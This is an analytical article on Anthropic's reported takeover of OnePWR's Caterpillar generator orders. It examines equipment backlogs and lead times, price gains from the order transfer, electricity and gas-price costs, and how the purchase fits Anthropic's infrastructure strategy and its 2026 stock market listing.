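Caterpillar can build a limited number of large generators a year, and customers have already ordered much of what it will build over the next few years. An order therefore comes with a production slot, a place in the schedule that determines when Caterpillar will build the machines. OnePWR placed its orders around late 2024. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Anthropic took over those orders and so avoided waiting for Caterpillar to fit another large order into its schedule.

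### Caterpillar's backlog

Caterpillar had record sales of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its backlog of undelivered orders was worth $78 billion, almost double a year earlier, according to Owens (2026) in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*. Sales grew by only 17% over the same year, according to EconoTimes' *Caterpillar’s Third-Quarter Sales and Revenues Climb 17% on Volume Growth* (2026), so orders have been arriving much faster than the company can fill them.

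Those totals include bulldozers and mining trucks. Manufacturing Dive reported that the backlog for large piston engines, the kind that drive generators, had grown more than 3.5 times between January 2024 and spring 2026. OnePWR placed its order partway through that rise.

Data centers compete for these machines with mines and with oil and gas companies. ProPetro, a Texas oilfield company, agreed to buy up to 2.1 GW of generating equipment over five years. Caterpillar's chief executive, Joseph Creed, said it was the sixth agreement with a customer seeking at least 1 GW. Data centers that run on grid power add to the demand by buying diesel generators for backup. *Data Centers Prompt U.S. Engine Manufacturing Buildout* (Funderburk, 2026) describes plans for 645 at a single complex in North Carolina. Anthropic would get about as many machines if its 1.7 GW consists of 2.5 MW engines.

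Some customers in the backlog may not be able to pay for their orders. OnePWR needed outside money to complete its purchase, and other small developers may need it too. If so, more orders could come up for sale, and real demand is somewhat lower than the backlog.

### New factories and other suppliers

In January 2024, Caterpillar planned to double its capacity for power generation equipment. It now intends to triple its capacity for large piston engines from 2024 levels and to invest heavily from 2027 through 2029. It also plans to have 2.5 times as much gas turbine capacity by 2030, according to Zia (2026).

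Part of the engine expansion is at Caterpillar's factory in Lafayette, Indiana, where the company is spending $725 million. The work includes a new 300,000-square-foot building for making and testing engines and generator sets, according to Power Progress' *Caterpillar breaks ground on large engine campus expansion*. Caterpillar has since announced plans to spend $890 million on manufacturing capacity, according to Manufacturing Today's *Caterpillar targets $890 million boost to manufacturing capacity*.

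Caterpillar will also gain capacity by restarting the 10 MW engine platform it dropped in 2022. Owens reported in August that the company's retail sales of power generation equipment had risen 72% over the year. Caterpillar has also repurposed a closed marine engine plant, according to Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings*. The two projects may well be the same, since ships commonly use engines of this size.

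Most of this new capacity will come too late for a buyer who wants power by 2028. It may also do little more than keep up with demand. If output of large engines triples while the backlog stays at 3.5 times its January 2024 level, clearing the backlog would take about 17% longer than it would have in January 2024.

Anthropic could have ordered from another manufacturer. Cummins, an American engine maker, is adding 4 MW gas generators that can serve as a data center's main power source, according to TechSpot, but it also reports record demand. Mesa Power Solutions has raised its output of gas generators to 2 GW a year, according to a press release in POWER Magazine, *Mesa Power Solutions Expands With $70 Million Wyoming Manufacturing Campus* (2026). An order of 1.7 GW would take up about ten months of that output, and Mesa has other customers.

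### How long is the wait?

The manufacturers' public statements give only a rough idea of the waiting times, and they are clearest for Caterpillar's own equipment.

**Large piston engines.** After Caterpillar's second-quarter results, Morningstar reported that the company was already taking orders into 2029 and 2030, even as it added capacity. A buyer ordering in late September 2026 would wait roughly two to four years for delivery in that period. The report covers power equipment in general, so the wait for a particular engine could be shorter or longer. Some earlier slots may also still be open, since a customer like ProPetro, which wants its machines spread over five years, would order that far ahead even without a queue.

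The shortage seemed milder a year earlier. In October 2025, Creed told analysts that Caterpillar was "able to meet the orders" and was watching lead times, according to Barchart. The backlog has almost doubled since then.

On the same call, Caterpillar's management said that rising orders were lengthening lead times for its large turbines, Barchart reported. These turbines are small by industry standards, since the Titan 350 produces only 38 MW. The statement didn't include the lead times themselves.

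GE Vernova, which makes the very large turbines that Caterpillar doesn't, has a $197 billion order backlog, according to a ServerNews headline. We can't tell from that figure how long a buyer would wait for a gas turbine, because GE Vernova also sells wind turbines, grid equipment and long-term maintenance contracts.

The Tom's Hardware headline said that Anthropic had skipped a "six-year waitlist". Six years from November 2026 would be late 2032, about two years beyond the latest orders that Morningstar mentions. Caterpillar's backlog doesn't suggest a six-year queue either. Zia expects the company's Power & Energy division, which makes the generators, to have revenue of $33.4 billion in 2026. Caterpillar's backlog for all its products is $78 billion, which would cover about 2.3 years of the division's sales at that rate even if the whole backlog belonged to it. Individual models could still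 have much longer queues than the average.

A six-year wait is more plausible for the largest turbines, which Anthropic did not buy. For Caterpillar equipment, taking over an order seems more likely to save about two years. Anthropic expects its generators between now and about autumn 2028, whereas a new order might have arrived during 2029 and 2030. The saving would be smaller if Caterpillar still had earlier slots to sell.

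OnePWR's own order supports a wait of this length. If the last machines arrive in autumn 2028, Caterpillar will have taken nearly four years to deliver the full order. However, OnePWR may have asked for staggered deliveries, which could account for some of that time.

### What has happened to prices?

ServerNews, citing the Financial Times, reports that OnePWR placed its order before a recent rise in prices, but gives no figure for the increase.

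Other evidence also points to higher prices. The Austin company probably expected prices to rise, since it negotiated an 8% annual cap on increases in its Caterpillar order. The profit margin of Caterpillar's Power & Energy division was 24.6% in the second quarter of 2026, up 2.5 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Morningstar. Higher prices could explain that increase, but so could spreading fixed costs over more sales.

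Tariffs also cost Caterpillar $600 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3.4% of its sales, and the company expected them to cost $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion for the full year, according to Manufacturing Dive. Caterpillar may have passed some of that cost on to customers, but tariffs of this size could explain only a small price rise.

### Who gained from the transfer?

An order at an old price is worth more when prices rise. Suppose, for illustration, that OnePWR agreed in 2024 to pay $1.7 billion for the machines and that they would now cost 20% more. Whoever held the order could then buy equipment worth $2.04 billion for $1.7 billion, a gain of $340 million.

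Who kept that gain would depend on the terms of the transfer. Anthropic would keep all $340 million if it only refunded OnePWR's payments and took over the rest of the bill, while OnePWR would get the full amount if Anthropic paid it a $340 million premium. If OnePWR's contract let Caterpillar raise the price over time, some of the gain would go to Caterpillar instead.

**It is unknown how much of the $3.4 billion is the generators' original price and how much, if any, is a premium to OnePWR.** The total also includes installation, so subtracting the current price of every machine wouldn't give the premium.

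Anthropic might have paid a premium to get generators sooner even if prices hadn't risen. Suppose the chips for a 1 GW data center cost $30 billion and stay useful for five years. Each month they sit without electricity then wastes $500 million of their value, so a $340 million premium would pay for itself if it brought the power forward by about three weeks. A company can avoid much of this waste by buying its chips later, but it still has to do without the computing in the meantime.

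OnePWR's bargaining position is hard to judge. It needed money and may have had to sell quickly, because a buyer that misses its payments can lose its deposit and its place in the queue. But it was selling something scarce and had hired an investment bank, which would normally approach several possible buyers. Competition among them would have pushed the price up. Anthropic was also already interested, since it had planned to buy electricity from OnePWR.

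The transfer gives Caterpillar a customer much better able to pay than OnePWR. But if OnePWR had dropped out, Caterpillar could probably have sold the same slots to someone else at a higher price. Caterpillar therefore had some reason to ask for better terms before agreeing to a transfer, though it isn't known whether it did.

### A slot is not yet working power

Taking over the order means Anthropic accepts the model, machine size and delivery dates that OnePWR chose for its own projects. Anthropic can change them only if Caterpillar agrees.

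The choice of model could matter for as long as the plant runs. If OnePWR ordered 2.5 MW engines, for example, Anthropic will have to look after about four times as many machines as it would with the 10 MW G20CM34. By Caterpillar's published figures, the G20CM34 would also burn about 6% less gas than the 2.5 MW G3520K. A company placing a new order might be able to choose the larger engine, if that is the platform Caterpillar is bringing back, but it would then have to wait for the machines.

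The delivery dates could cause trouble if they don't match the construction schedule. Generators that arrive before a site is ready need storage and upkeep, and warranties on such equipment often expire a fixed time after delivery, even if the machines have never run. If construction finishes first, the data center has to find other power or wait. No site has been announced, so it isn't possible to say whether the generators are more likely to arrive too early or too late.

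Anthropic also needs equipment that the deal may not include. The S-1 lists transformers and substations, along with turbines and generators, as equipment that takes years to procure. Hong reported that, according to the filing, manufacturers also face higher prices, tariffs and limited production capacity. EconoTimes reported from the same filing that new power sources, transmission projects and grid connections can also take years to develop. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in an S-1, so these warnings are a poor guide to how long any particular item takes.

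But Anthropic was worried about the problem well before it had shares to sell. In July 2025, it urged the US government to support domestic production of turbines and critical grid components with loans and loan guarantees, and to build strategic reserves of them. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) also found weaknesses in many energy equipment supply chains, including those for the electrical equipment that AI data centers need.

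Transformers could be the next obstacle. An on-site plant normally needs them to raise the generators' voltage, which limits losses as power crosses a large campus, and to lower it again for the computers. Large transformers usually take two to four years to arrive. If Anthropic ordered them only when it made the deal in September 2026, they would arrive between autumn 2028 and autumn 2030, after the last of the generators. Smaller transformers may come sooner, and OnePWR or a data center developer may already have some on order. Otherwise, Anthropic could lose much of the two years it saved on generators.

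The shortage could also ease before the plant is finished. Creed said in the summer that "no one is slowing down at the moment", but a prominent short seller has bet that Caterpillar's share price will fall. Morningstar, which is optimistic about the company, concedes that its valuation assumes "tremendous growth". If demand for AI computing is lower than expected just as the new factories open, generators will become cheaper and easier to get. Anthropic would then have paid for a place in a queue that had largely disappeared, and any machines it didn't need would sell for less.

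## What would the electricity cost, and who carries the fuel risk?

Anthropic is paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity, or $2,000 per kilowatt, including some installation work. A finished plant may cost more, since no account of the deal mentions batteries, large transformers or a pipeline connection.

Other gas plants give a rough comparison:

- **Simple-cycle turbines:** about $790 per kilowatt for the 456 MW plant that NRG Energy is building at its Wharton site in Houston, with a state loan agreed in 2025.
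- **Combined-cycle plants:** about $1,300 per kilowatt for NRG's 721 MW unit at Cedar Bayou, also in Texas. John Ketchum, who runs the power company NextEra, gave a much higher figure of $2,400 in 2025, up from $785 in 2022.
- **Piston engines:** about $1,800 per kilowatt at 2019 prices, from a study that the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy did for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The study assumed a plant of only 21 MW, and small plants cost more per kilowatt.

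The two Texas figures are budgets, and NRG may have secured its turbines before prices rose. Even so, $2,000 looks high for engines or simple-cycle turbines bought in such large numbers. It is close to what Ketchum would expect to pay for a combined-cycle plant, which burns much less gas.

### The cost of a megawatt-hour

The main costs of a generator's electricity are the capital invested in the plant, the fuel, and the upkeep. The calculation below assumes a capacity factor of 80%, at which the generators would produce 11.9 TWh a year. The other assumptions are also illustrative, because Anthropic has published no operating costs.

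The purchase price becomes a yearly charge in the same way that a house price becomes mortgage payments. For a price P, a yearly return r and a life of n years, the charge is

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

With a 10% return and a 20-year life, $3.4 billion becomes about $399 million a year, or $33.50 for each megawatt-hour.

The fuel cost is the heat rate multiplied by the price of gas. A heat rate of 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour falls between the adjusted figures for Caterpillar's G3520K engine (8.2) and Titan 350 turbine (9.4). At $4 per MMBtu, the US price that the IEA used, fuel costs $34. Parts, oil, mechanics and overhauls might add $12. The total is

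$33.50 + $34.00 + $12.00 = $79.50 per megawatt-hour,

or about $950 million a year.

The cost depends heavily on how much the generators run. A plant without a grid connection needs spare machines, so a capacity factor of 60% may be more realistic. That would spread the same yearly charge over fewer megawatt-hours and raise the total to about $91 per megawatt-hour. If Anthropic used the generators for only five years and then couldn't sell them, the total at an 80% capacity factor would be about $121. Each additional $100 million of equipment would add about $1 per megawatt-hour.

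American industrial customers paid roughly $86 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity in 2025, and those in Texas paid roughly $65. A large data center negotiates its own rate, so these averages are only a guide. On-site power at $80 to $91 per megawatt-hour, excluding batteries and transformers, would cost about as much as the national average but 20% to 40% more than the Texas average. This broadly matches the IEA's finding that on-site gas power typically costs more than grid power.

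With gas at $4, electricity from a combined-cycle plant built at Ketchum's $2,400 per kilowatt would cost nearly the same as electricity from Anthropic's generators. The plant's yearly charge would be about $7 per megawatt-hour higher, but its fuel would cost about $9 less. Anthropic's generators offer earlier delivery, but they would clearly be worse on cost if gas became more expensive or if the combined-cycle plant cost closer to NRG's $1,300.

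### How much does the gas price matter?

At 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, generating 11.9 TWh of electricity takes about 101 million MMBtu of gas a year. Each $1 rise in the gas price per MMBtu adds about $100 million to the yearly fuel bill.

| Delivered gas price (per MMBtu) | Fuel per year | Total cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $304 million | $71.00 |
| $4 | $405 million | $79.50 |
| $6 | $608 million | $96.50 |
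| $9 | $911 million | $122.00 |

The $9 case is plausible. The US benchmark price, set at the Henry Hub pipeline junction in Louisiana, came close to that for a month in the summer of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Gas is much cheaper now. Henry Hub averaged $2.93 from June to August 2026, 6% less than a year earlier, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). In November the EIA forecast an average of $2.88 for 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). Pipeline delivery costs extra, so the $4 used above leaves a little over $1 to cover delivery and any rise in the gas price.

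The EIA's price forecast for 2027 has fallen quickly. It was $3.49 in July and $3.31 in August, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA August STEO* (2026). By October it was $3.16, as EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) shows, and a warm start to November helped bring it down to $2.88. The drop since July is worth about $60 million a year to a plant of this size. Traders may not share the EIA's view. A gas contract on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid was trading at $3.64 on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Natural Gas Contract Rises 3.13% After EIA Forecast Cut* (2026), although that isn't a price for physical gas.

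These forecasts all end by 2027, before the last of Anthropic's generators are due. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) looks further ahead, with 11 scenarios, but the agency describes it as "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions". Nobody can forecast the cost of gas over a 20-year plant life with much confidence.

The price of gas also depends on location. Gas from the Marcellus and Utica fields of Appalachia sold for far less than the Henry Hub price all summer, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Henry Hub Averaged $2.93 This Summer; Marcellus Gas Fetched Far Less* (2026). Producers in West Texas have at times paid buyers to take gas because the pipelines out of the region were full. A data center near such fields could get very cheap fuel for a while. But local prices tend to rise when new pipelines let producers sell elsewhere, or when other data centers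 move in for the cheap gas.

### Who pays if gas gets more expensive?

Anthropic carries the fuel risk at some of its planned data centers. In its amended S-1 of 2 November, the company disclosed that certain facilities will have on-site gas generation and that the fuel expenses and related charges are passed on to it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). Under such a clause, called a pass-through, the plant's owner buys the gas and adds the cost to the customer's bill, so the owner neither gains nor loses when the gas price changes.

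These pass-throughs have no cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the original October filing. Some of the power and data center arrangements run for an initial 20 years, with payments that rise every year. They also include take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic owes money for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. Separately, Anthropic guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data center operator's power purchase contract, so it could have to pay if the operator doesn't.

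The filing doesn't connect any of these terms to OnePWR, as EconoTimes noted, so they could all concern other sites. But owning the generators would leave Anthropic with much the same fuel risk. If Anthropic runs the plant itself, it buys the gas. If it puts the generators in a landlord's data center, the landlord will probably want to pass the fuel costs on to Anthropic, under terms like those Anthropic has already accepted elsewhere.

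The original plan to buy electricity from OnePWR might not have protected Anthropic from rising gas prices either. A small developer could hardly promise a fixed electricity price for many years without fixing its own fuel cost, and lenders usually insist that someone with more money take the fuel-price risk.

Anthropic can limit the fuel risk by agreeing on a fixed price with a gas producer or by buying futures, contracts that lock in a price for later delivery. Both work best for the next few years, because few sellers will commit to a price for 20 years. Futures tied to Henry Hub also don't cover a rise in the local price. Spot prices in the Northeast and Appalachia rose by up to 58% in late October despite warm weather, according to a headline on Marcellus Drilling News. It isn't known whether Anthropic has any such protection.

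A data center that runs on gas generators trades volatile electricity prices for volatile gas prices. The two tend to rise together, because gas plants often set the price of electricity on the grid. *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, nevertheless lists less exposure to volatile power markets among the reasons that data centers choose on-site power.

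### Pipelines and competition for gas

Anthropic also warns investors about its gas supply in a part of the S-1 titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", where its main worry is getting enough pipeline capacity, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). The publication covers the gas industry, which would like more pipelines, so it has some reason to stress that point.

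At full output, 1.7 GW of generators would burn about 350,000 MMBtu a day, or roughly 350 million cubic feet of gas. A plant that can't rely on the grid needs firm pipeline capacity, which the pipeline company reserves for it and must provide even on the coldest days. The customer pays for that reservation every day, even when it burns little gas. Interruptible capacity costs less, but the pipeline company can cut it off when other customers need the space, usually in a cold spell. If existing pipelines have no firm capacity left, someone has to build more, and that can easily take longer than building the data center.

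The generators would have little effect on the national gas supply. They would use an average of about 0.28 billion cubic feet a day, while the EIA expects US exports of liquefied natural gas to grow by roughly 11 times that amount, 3 billion cubic feet a day, in 2026 alone. Local competition is the greater problem because, according to the S-1 passage Hong quoted, on-site generation of this kind is feasible only in some jurisdictions.

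Many other developers are also turning to on-site gas power. The research firm Cleanview estimated in October that 110 GW of such projects were under way, up from 20 GW in the summer of 2025, according to Latitude Media. The newsletter's author, Boudreau, expects this competition to raise gas prices at a time when the war with Iran and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz have increased demand for American exports. Aggarwal and Van Nostrand make a similar argument in Heatmap News' *Electricity Isn’t the Only Thing Getting More Expensive Because of AI* (2026), an opinion piece on what data centers could cost households that heat with gas.

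Benchmark natural gas prices have fallen during 2026. The EIA attributed low summer prices to record production, full storage, maintenance at export plants, and more solar and wind power. But most of the power plants planned for data centers aren't running yet, so this year's prices are weak evidence of what gas will cost once they are.

### Why pay more for power?

Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW of capacity, according to PitchBook (2026). Drawing 300 MW all year at $91 per megawatt-hour would cost about $240 million, or 1.6% of the annual rent.

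That comparison makes power look cheaper than it usually is, because the rent also covers the building, SpaceX's profit and presumably the electricity itself. Chips that Anthropic leases directly should cost less. In the earlier example, $30 billion of chips for a 1 GW data center, used for five years, cost $6 billion a year. Anthropic's generators, running at 60% of capacity, could supply that data center for about $810 million a year, or about 13% of the chip cost. A power bill of that size would be worth managing carefully, but a 30% increase in it would add less than 4% to the combined cost of chips and power.

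Each month of delay could cost Anthropic more in lost revenue than a year of power from the generators. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about $1.83 of revenue for each dollar spent. Suppose the chips and power for a 1 GW data center cost about $7 billion a year and bring in revenue at the same rate. Each month of delay would then cost Anthropic roughly $1.1 billion in revenue.

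If Anthropic could postpone all of its spending on the data center, each month of waiting for power would cost it only the lost revenue minus the postponed costs, about $480 million. Generating power on site at $91 per megawatt-hour instead of buying it at the Texas average of $65 would cost about $230 million more a year. Getting power one month earlier would therefore pay for about two years of that difference.

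The calculation assumes that an additional data center would earn as much as Anthropic's existing ones. That may be too generous, because some computing goes to research and brings in no revenue for a long time. But Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described computing capacity as a potential bottleneck and wanted to know what happens financially if projects for 2027 and 2028 are late.

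The benefit of an early start is temporary. If the grid catches up, Anthropic would still have a plant that could last 20 years. Its leases for chips supplied through Broadcom run for only five years, so the plant could outlast several generations of the chips it powers.

The generators could still be useful in that case. Once Anthropic has paid for them, running them costs only the fuel and upkeep, about $46 per megawatt-hour with gas at $4. A data center that later got a grid connection at $65 would save money by using its generators until gas reached about $6.20. Above that price it could switch to the grid, provided grid prices hadn't risen too. A site with no grid connection would have to pay the market price for gas or shut down some of its computers.

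## How does the purchase fit Anthropic's infrastructure plan and its stock market listing?

In its S-1, Anthropic told investors about Anthropic Direct, a new way of getting computing capacity. The company leases chips and places them in data centers dedicated to it, instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud provider.

This lets Anthropic secure data center space early and put off the larger spending on chips until it has a better idea of what it needs, according to the passage that Hong quoted. Data centers take longer to obtain than chips but cost less. Anthropic usually arranges computing only 12 to 18 months before using it, and it runs its models on four families of chips, so it can fill a finished building with whichever chips suit it best at the time. The first Anthropic Direct data center opened this year, according to Global Data Center Hub.

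### Where the generators fit

Generators suit this approach because they take years to arrive and cost little compared with chips. 22V Research (2026) put the yearly cost per megawatt at about $2 million for a building with power and about $16 million for computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in recent deals. Anthropic's generators cost about $399 million a year, given the 10% return and 20-year life assumed earlier. That is $300,000 to $400,000 per megawatt of the 1.0 to 1.3 GW of data center load they could support, or roughly 2% of the price of the computing.

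If the last generators arrive in autumn 2028 and go straight into use, Anthropic could wait until 2027 to choose the chips they will power. A wrong guess about demand would also be fairly cheap. If Anthropic never used the generators and resold them for half the purchase price, it would lose $1.7 billion.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centers. But the generator purchase goes further, because Anthropic is securing the power equipment itself.

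Anthropic could still hand the generators over to a company that leases it data centers. One candidate is Theseus Infrastructure, which was set up to build data centers and lease them to Anthropic, at first mainly in the United States. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds would own Theseus together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Nobody has reported a link between Theseus and the generators.

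Anthropic has so far owned little of its infrastructure. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a seventh of the price of the generators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. But Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 to expect more capital spending and more leases, so the generators may be an early sign of that change.

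### How large is the deal for Anthropic?

The first public S-1 left Anthropic's total spending commitments blank, so outsiders added up the parts they could see. Forlini estimated $542 billion to $567 billion, while the AI commentator Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of which it expects to incur by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

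| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $3.4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments | $900.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Commitments through 2030 | $451.6 billion | 0.8% |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | 4.8% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 20% |
| Short-term computing, third quarter of 2026 | $5.0 billion | 68% |

Rijo reported that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone grew by $6.8 billion between two filings a week apart. That increase is twice the price of the generators.

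Anthropic's spending on short-term computing is a more useful comparison for the price of the generators. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on this computing, which it rents at short notice for much more than it pays under multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program. If the short-term capacity costs 25% more, Anthropic paid a premium of $1 billion in one quarter. At that rate, the premium would equal the full price of the generators in about ten months. If the generators help a dedicated data center open sooner, Anthropic could drop some of this capacity, but only once the building and chips are ready too.

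Anthropic's filings don't appear to list the purchase. EconoTimes reported that the 2 November version doesn't name OnePWR or make clear whether its total for commitments includes the generators. It probably should if Anthropic signed in late September, because the total covers commitments as of 30 September as well as later ones. The $5.5 billion increase in the total between 2 and 10 November is therefore unlikely to come from adding the generator deal.

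The omission is only weak evidence against the FT's report. A company has to tell investors about anything important enough to affect their decisions, and Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have decided that a purchase amounting to 0.4% of its commitments didn't need a separate mention.

### Did Anthropic gain "power autonomy"?

According to a summary published with Hong's article, Anthropic had "secured power autonomy" ahead of its listing. The deal does give the company control of equipment that others may wait years for, and if one project fails, it can move the generators to another.

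The purchase also makes Anthropic slightly less dependent on its competitors, because they cannot divert generators that it owns. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing and also sell their own AI products. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these companies could put their own needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders, Forlini reported.

The generators would power only a small part of Anthropic's computing, so "autonomy" is too strong. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the company expects to incur about $381 billion of its commitments, or $117 billion a year. At 22V Research's figure of $16 million per megawatt, $117 billion would pay for about 7.3 GW, of which the generators could support 14% to 18%. This is a very rough estimate, since some of the money will go to other things and some chips cost less per megawatt than Nvidia's.

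Even for that share, Anthropic still needs gas, pipeline capacity, air permits and contractors. Its landlords also have to raise money, get approvals and finish their data centers. Any of these steps can fail, and if one does, having generators ready won't help much. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include a right to terminate.

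Some of the financing comes from the suppliers that Anthropic wants to depend on less. Forlini listed potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

### From filing to first trade

Anthropic started the listing process months before the reported generator deal. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The public steps came in the autumn:

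- **26 October:** Anthropic published the first version of the S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the share price and the number of shares blank.
- **2 November:** The first amendment added results for the third quarter.
- **10 November:** The second amendment raised the total for spending commitments. By then Anthropic was seeking $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares, Hong reported.
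- **17 November:** The price range and number of shares were still the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- **18 November:** Anthropic set the price at $83, above the range. That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).
- **19 November:** The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

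The shares opened at $111.50 but closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Published figures for the money raised differ because they count different shares. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) gave around $81 billion and called the offering the biggest of all time. SpaceX set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each would have raised only $58 billion to $64 billion.

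In the final sale, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1,127 million shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The other 980 million shares, at $83 each, raised $81.3 billion. Most of the increase over the earlier range came from selling more shares, since the higher price accounts for only about $4 billion of the $17 billion above the top of that range.

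With the option, the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These shares generally have no voting rights, so they give Anthropic's suppliers a larger financial interest in the company but little formal say in how it is run.

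In total, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. The generators cost about 2.9% of that, but the company didn't need the listing to pay for them. According to Mowshowitz, it already had $131 billion on hand in October.

### What analysts said about power and spending

Before the public filing, an analyst interviewed by Morningstar wanted to know how much of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction and when it would have power. If capacity came late, the analyst said, Anthropic would have to limit customers' use, temporarily turn away new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. The third-quarter results suggest that Anthropic was already making such purchases.

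Anthropic could also lose some of its current capacity before the replacements are ready. Cape Fear Advisors pointed to two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose both by the end of May. The last generators may not arrive until more than a year later.

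Other analysts worried that Anthropic had committed to too much. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that Anthropic has made long commitments to buy computing, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of that computing. The generators add slightly to this risk.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the public filing, put the company's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. PitchBook estimated that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by 70% to 81%.

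Expensive electricity alone is unlikely to cause a fall that large. Power from Anthropic's generators would cost about $810 million a year at a capacity factor of 60%. Doubling that cost would lower the gross margin by only about 1.2 percentage points if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Delays in getting power could do more damage because of the revenue at stake each month.

Global Data Center Hub considers power the main constraint in the filing. It argues that a lender can recover money from the chips if a chip lease fails, but not from a gas plant built for Anthropic. That is probably too pessimistic for this purchase if the machines are small engines, since another data center or an oilfield company could use them. The pipeline connection and foundations would be much harder to resell.

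22V Research was more positive, suggesting that Anthropic could keep more of the profit by leasing powered buildings directly instead of paying another company for ready-to-use computing capacity. Buying generators extends this approach, but Anthropic also takes on the work and risk of supplying its own power.

### Was the purchase timed for the listing?

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 in June and published the S-1 in late October. The reported generator deal came between the two, in September, about eight weeks before trading began. Hong mistakenly wrote that Anthropic filed the S-1 that same month.

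This timing is weak evidence of a motive because Anthropic was signing infrastructure deals throughout 2026, and almost any large purchase that year would have been close to some step in the listing. Anthropic announced Theseus in August and made several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Forlini dated the start of the Anthropic Direct purchase commitments and leases to around 30 September.

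The timing of the purchase may have depended more on OnePWR's finances than on Anthropic's plans, because the seller needed money to complete its order.

The public learned of the purchase from a newspaper rather than from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors. This suggests that Anthropic didn't buy the generators to impress investors, since it would then presumably have described the purchase in the prospectus.

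The listing may still have had some influence on the purchase, though no public document or named person supports this. Anthropic knew that investors would ask whether its data centers would have power on time, and generators on order would have given its executives a better answer in private meetings. None of the coverage attributes the higher share price to the generators.

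## Is it the largest purchase of its kind, and how do other AI companies get power?

According to Stan, the Financial Times called the deal the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. That description covers only equipment purchases. Google paid more for a company that develops power projects, and Amazon has signed a power contract worth about five times as much as Anthropic's deal.

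Some later accounts left out the qualifications. Chang dropped the word "known". Hong called the deal the largest "direct investment" in generating equipment by an AI company, a phrase that could also cover equipment bought in several deals. The headline of Hong's article went further, calling it "the largest of its kind".

"Known" matters because AI companies rarely announce equipment orders. The names of the technology companies behind private power plants are mostly hard to find in public documents, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's name came out only because someone spoke to the FT. A larger purchase by another AI company could easily have stayed private.

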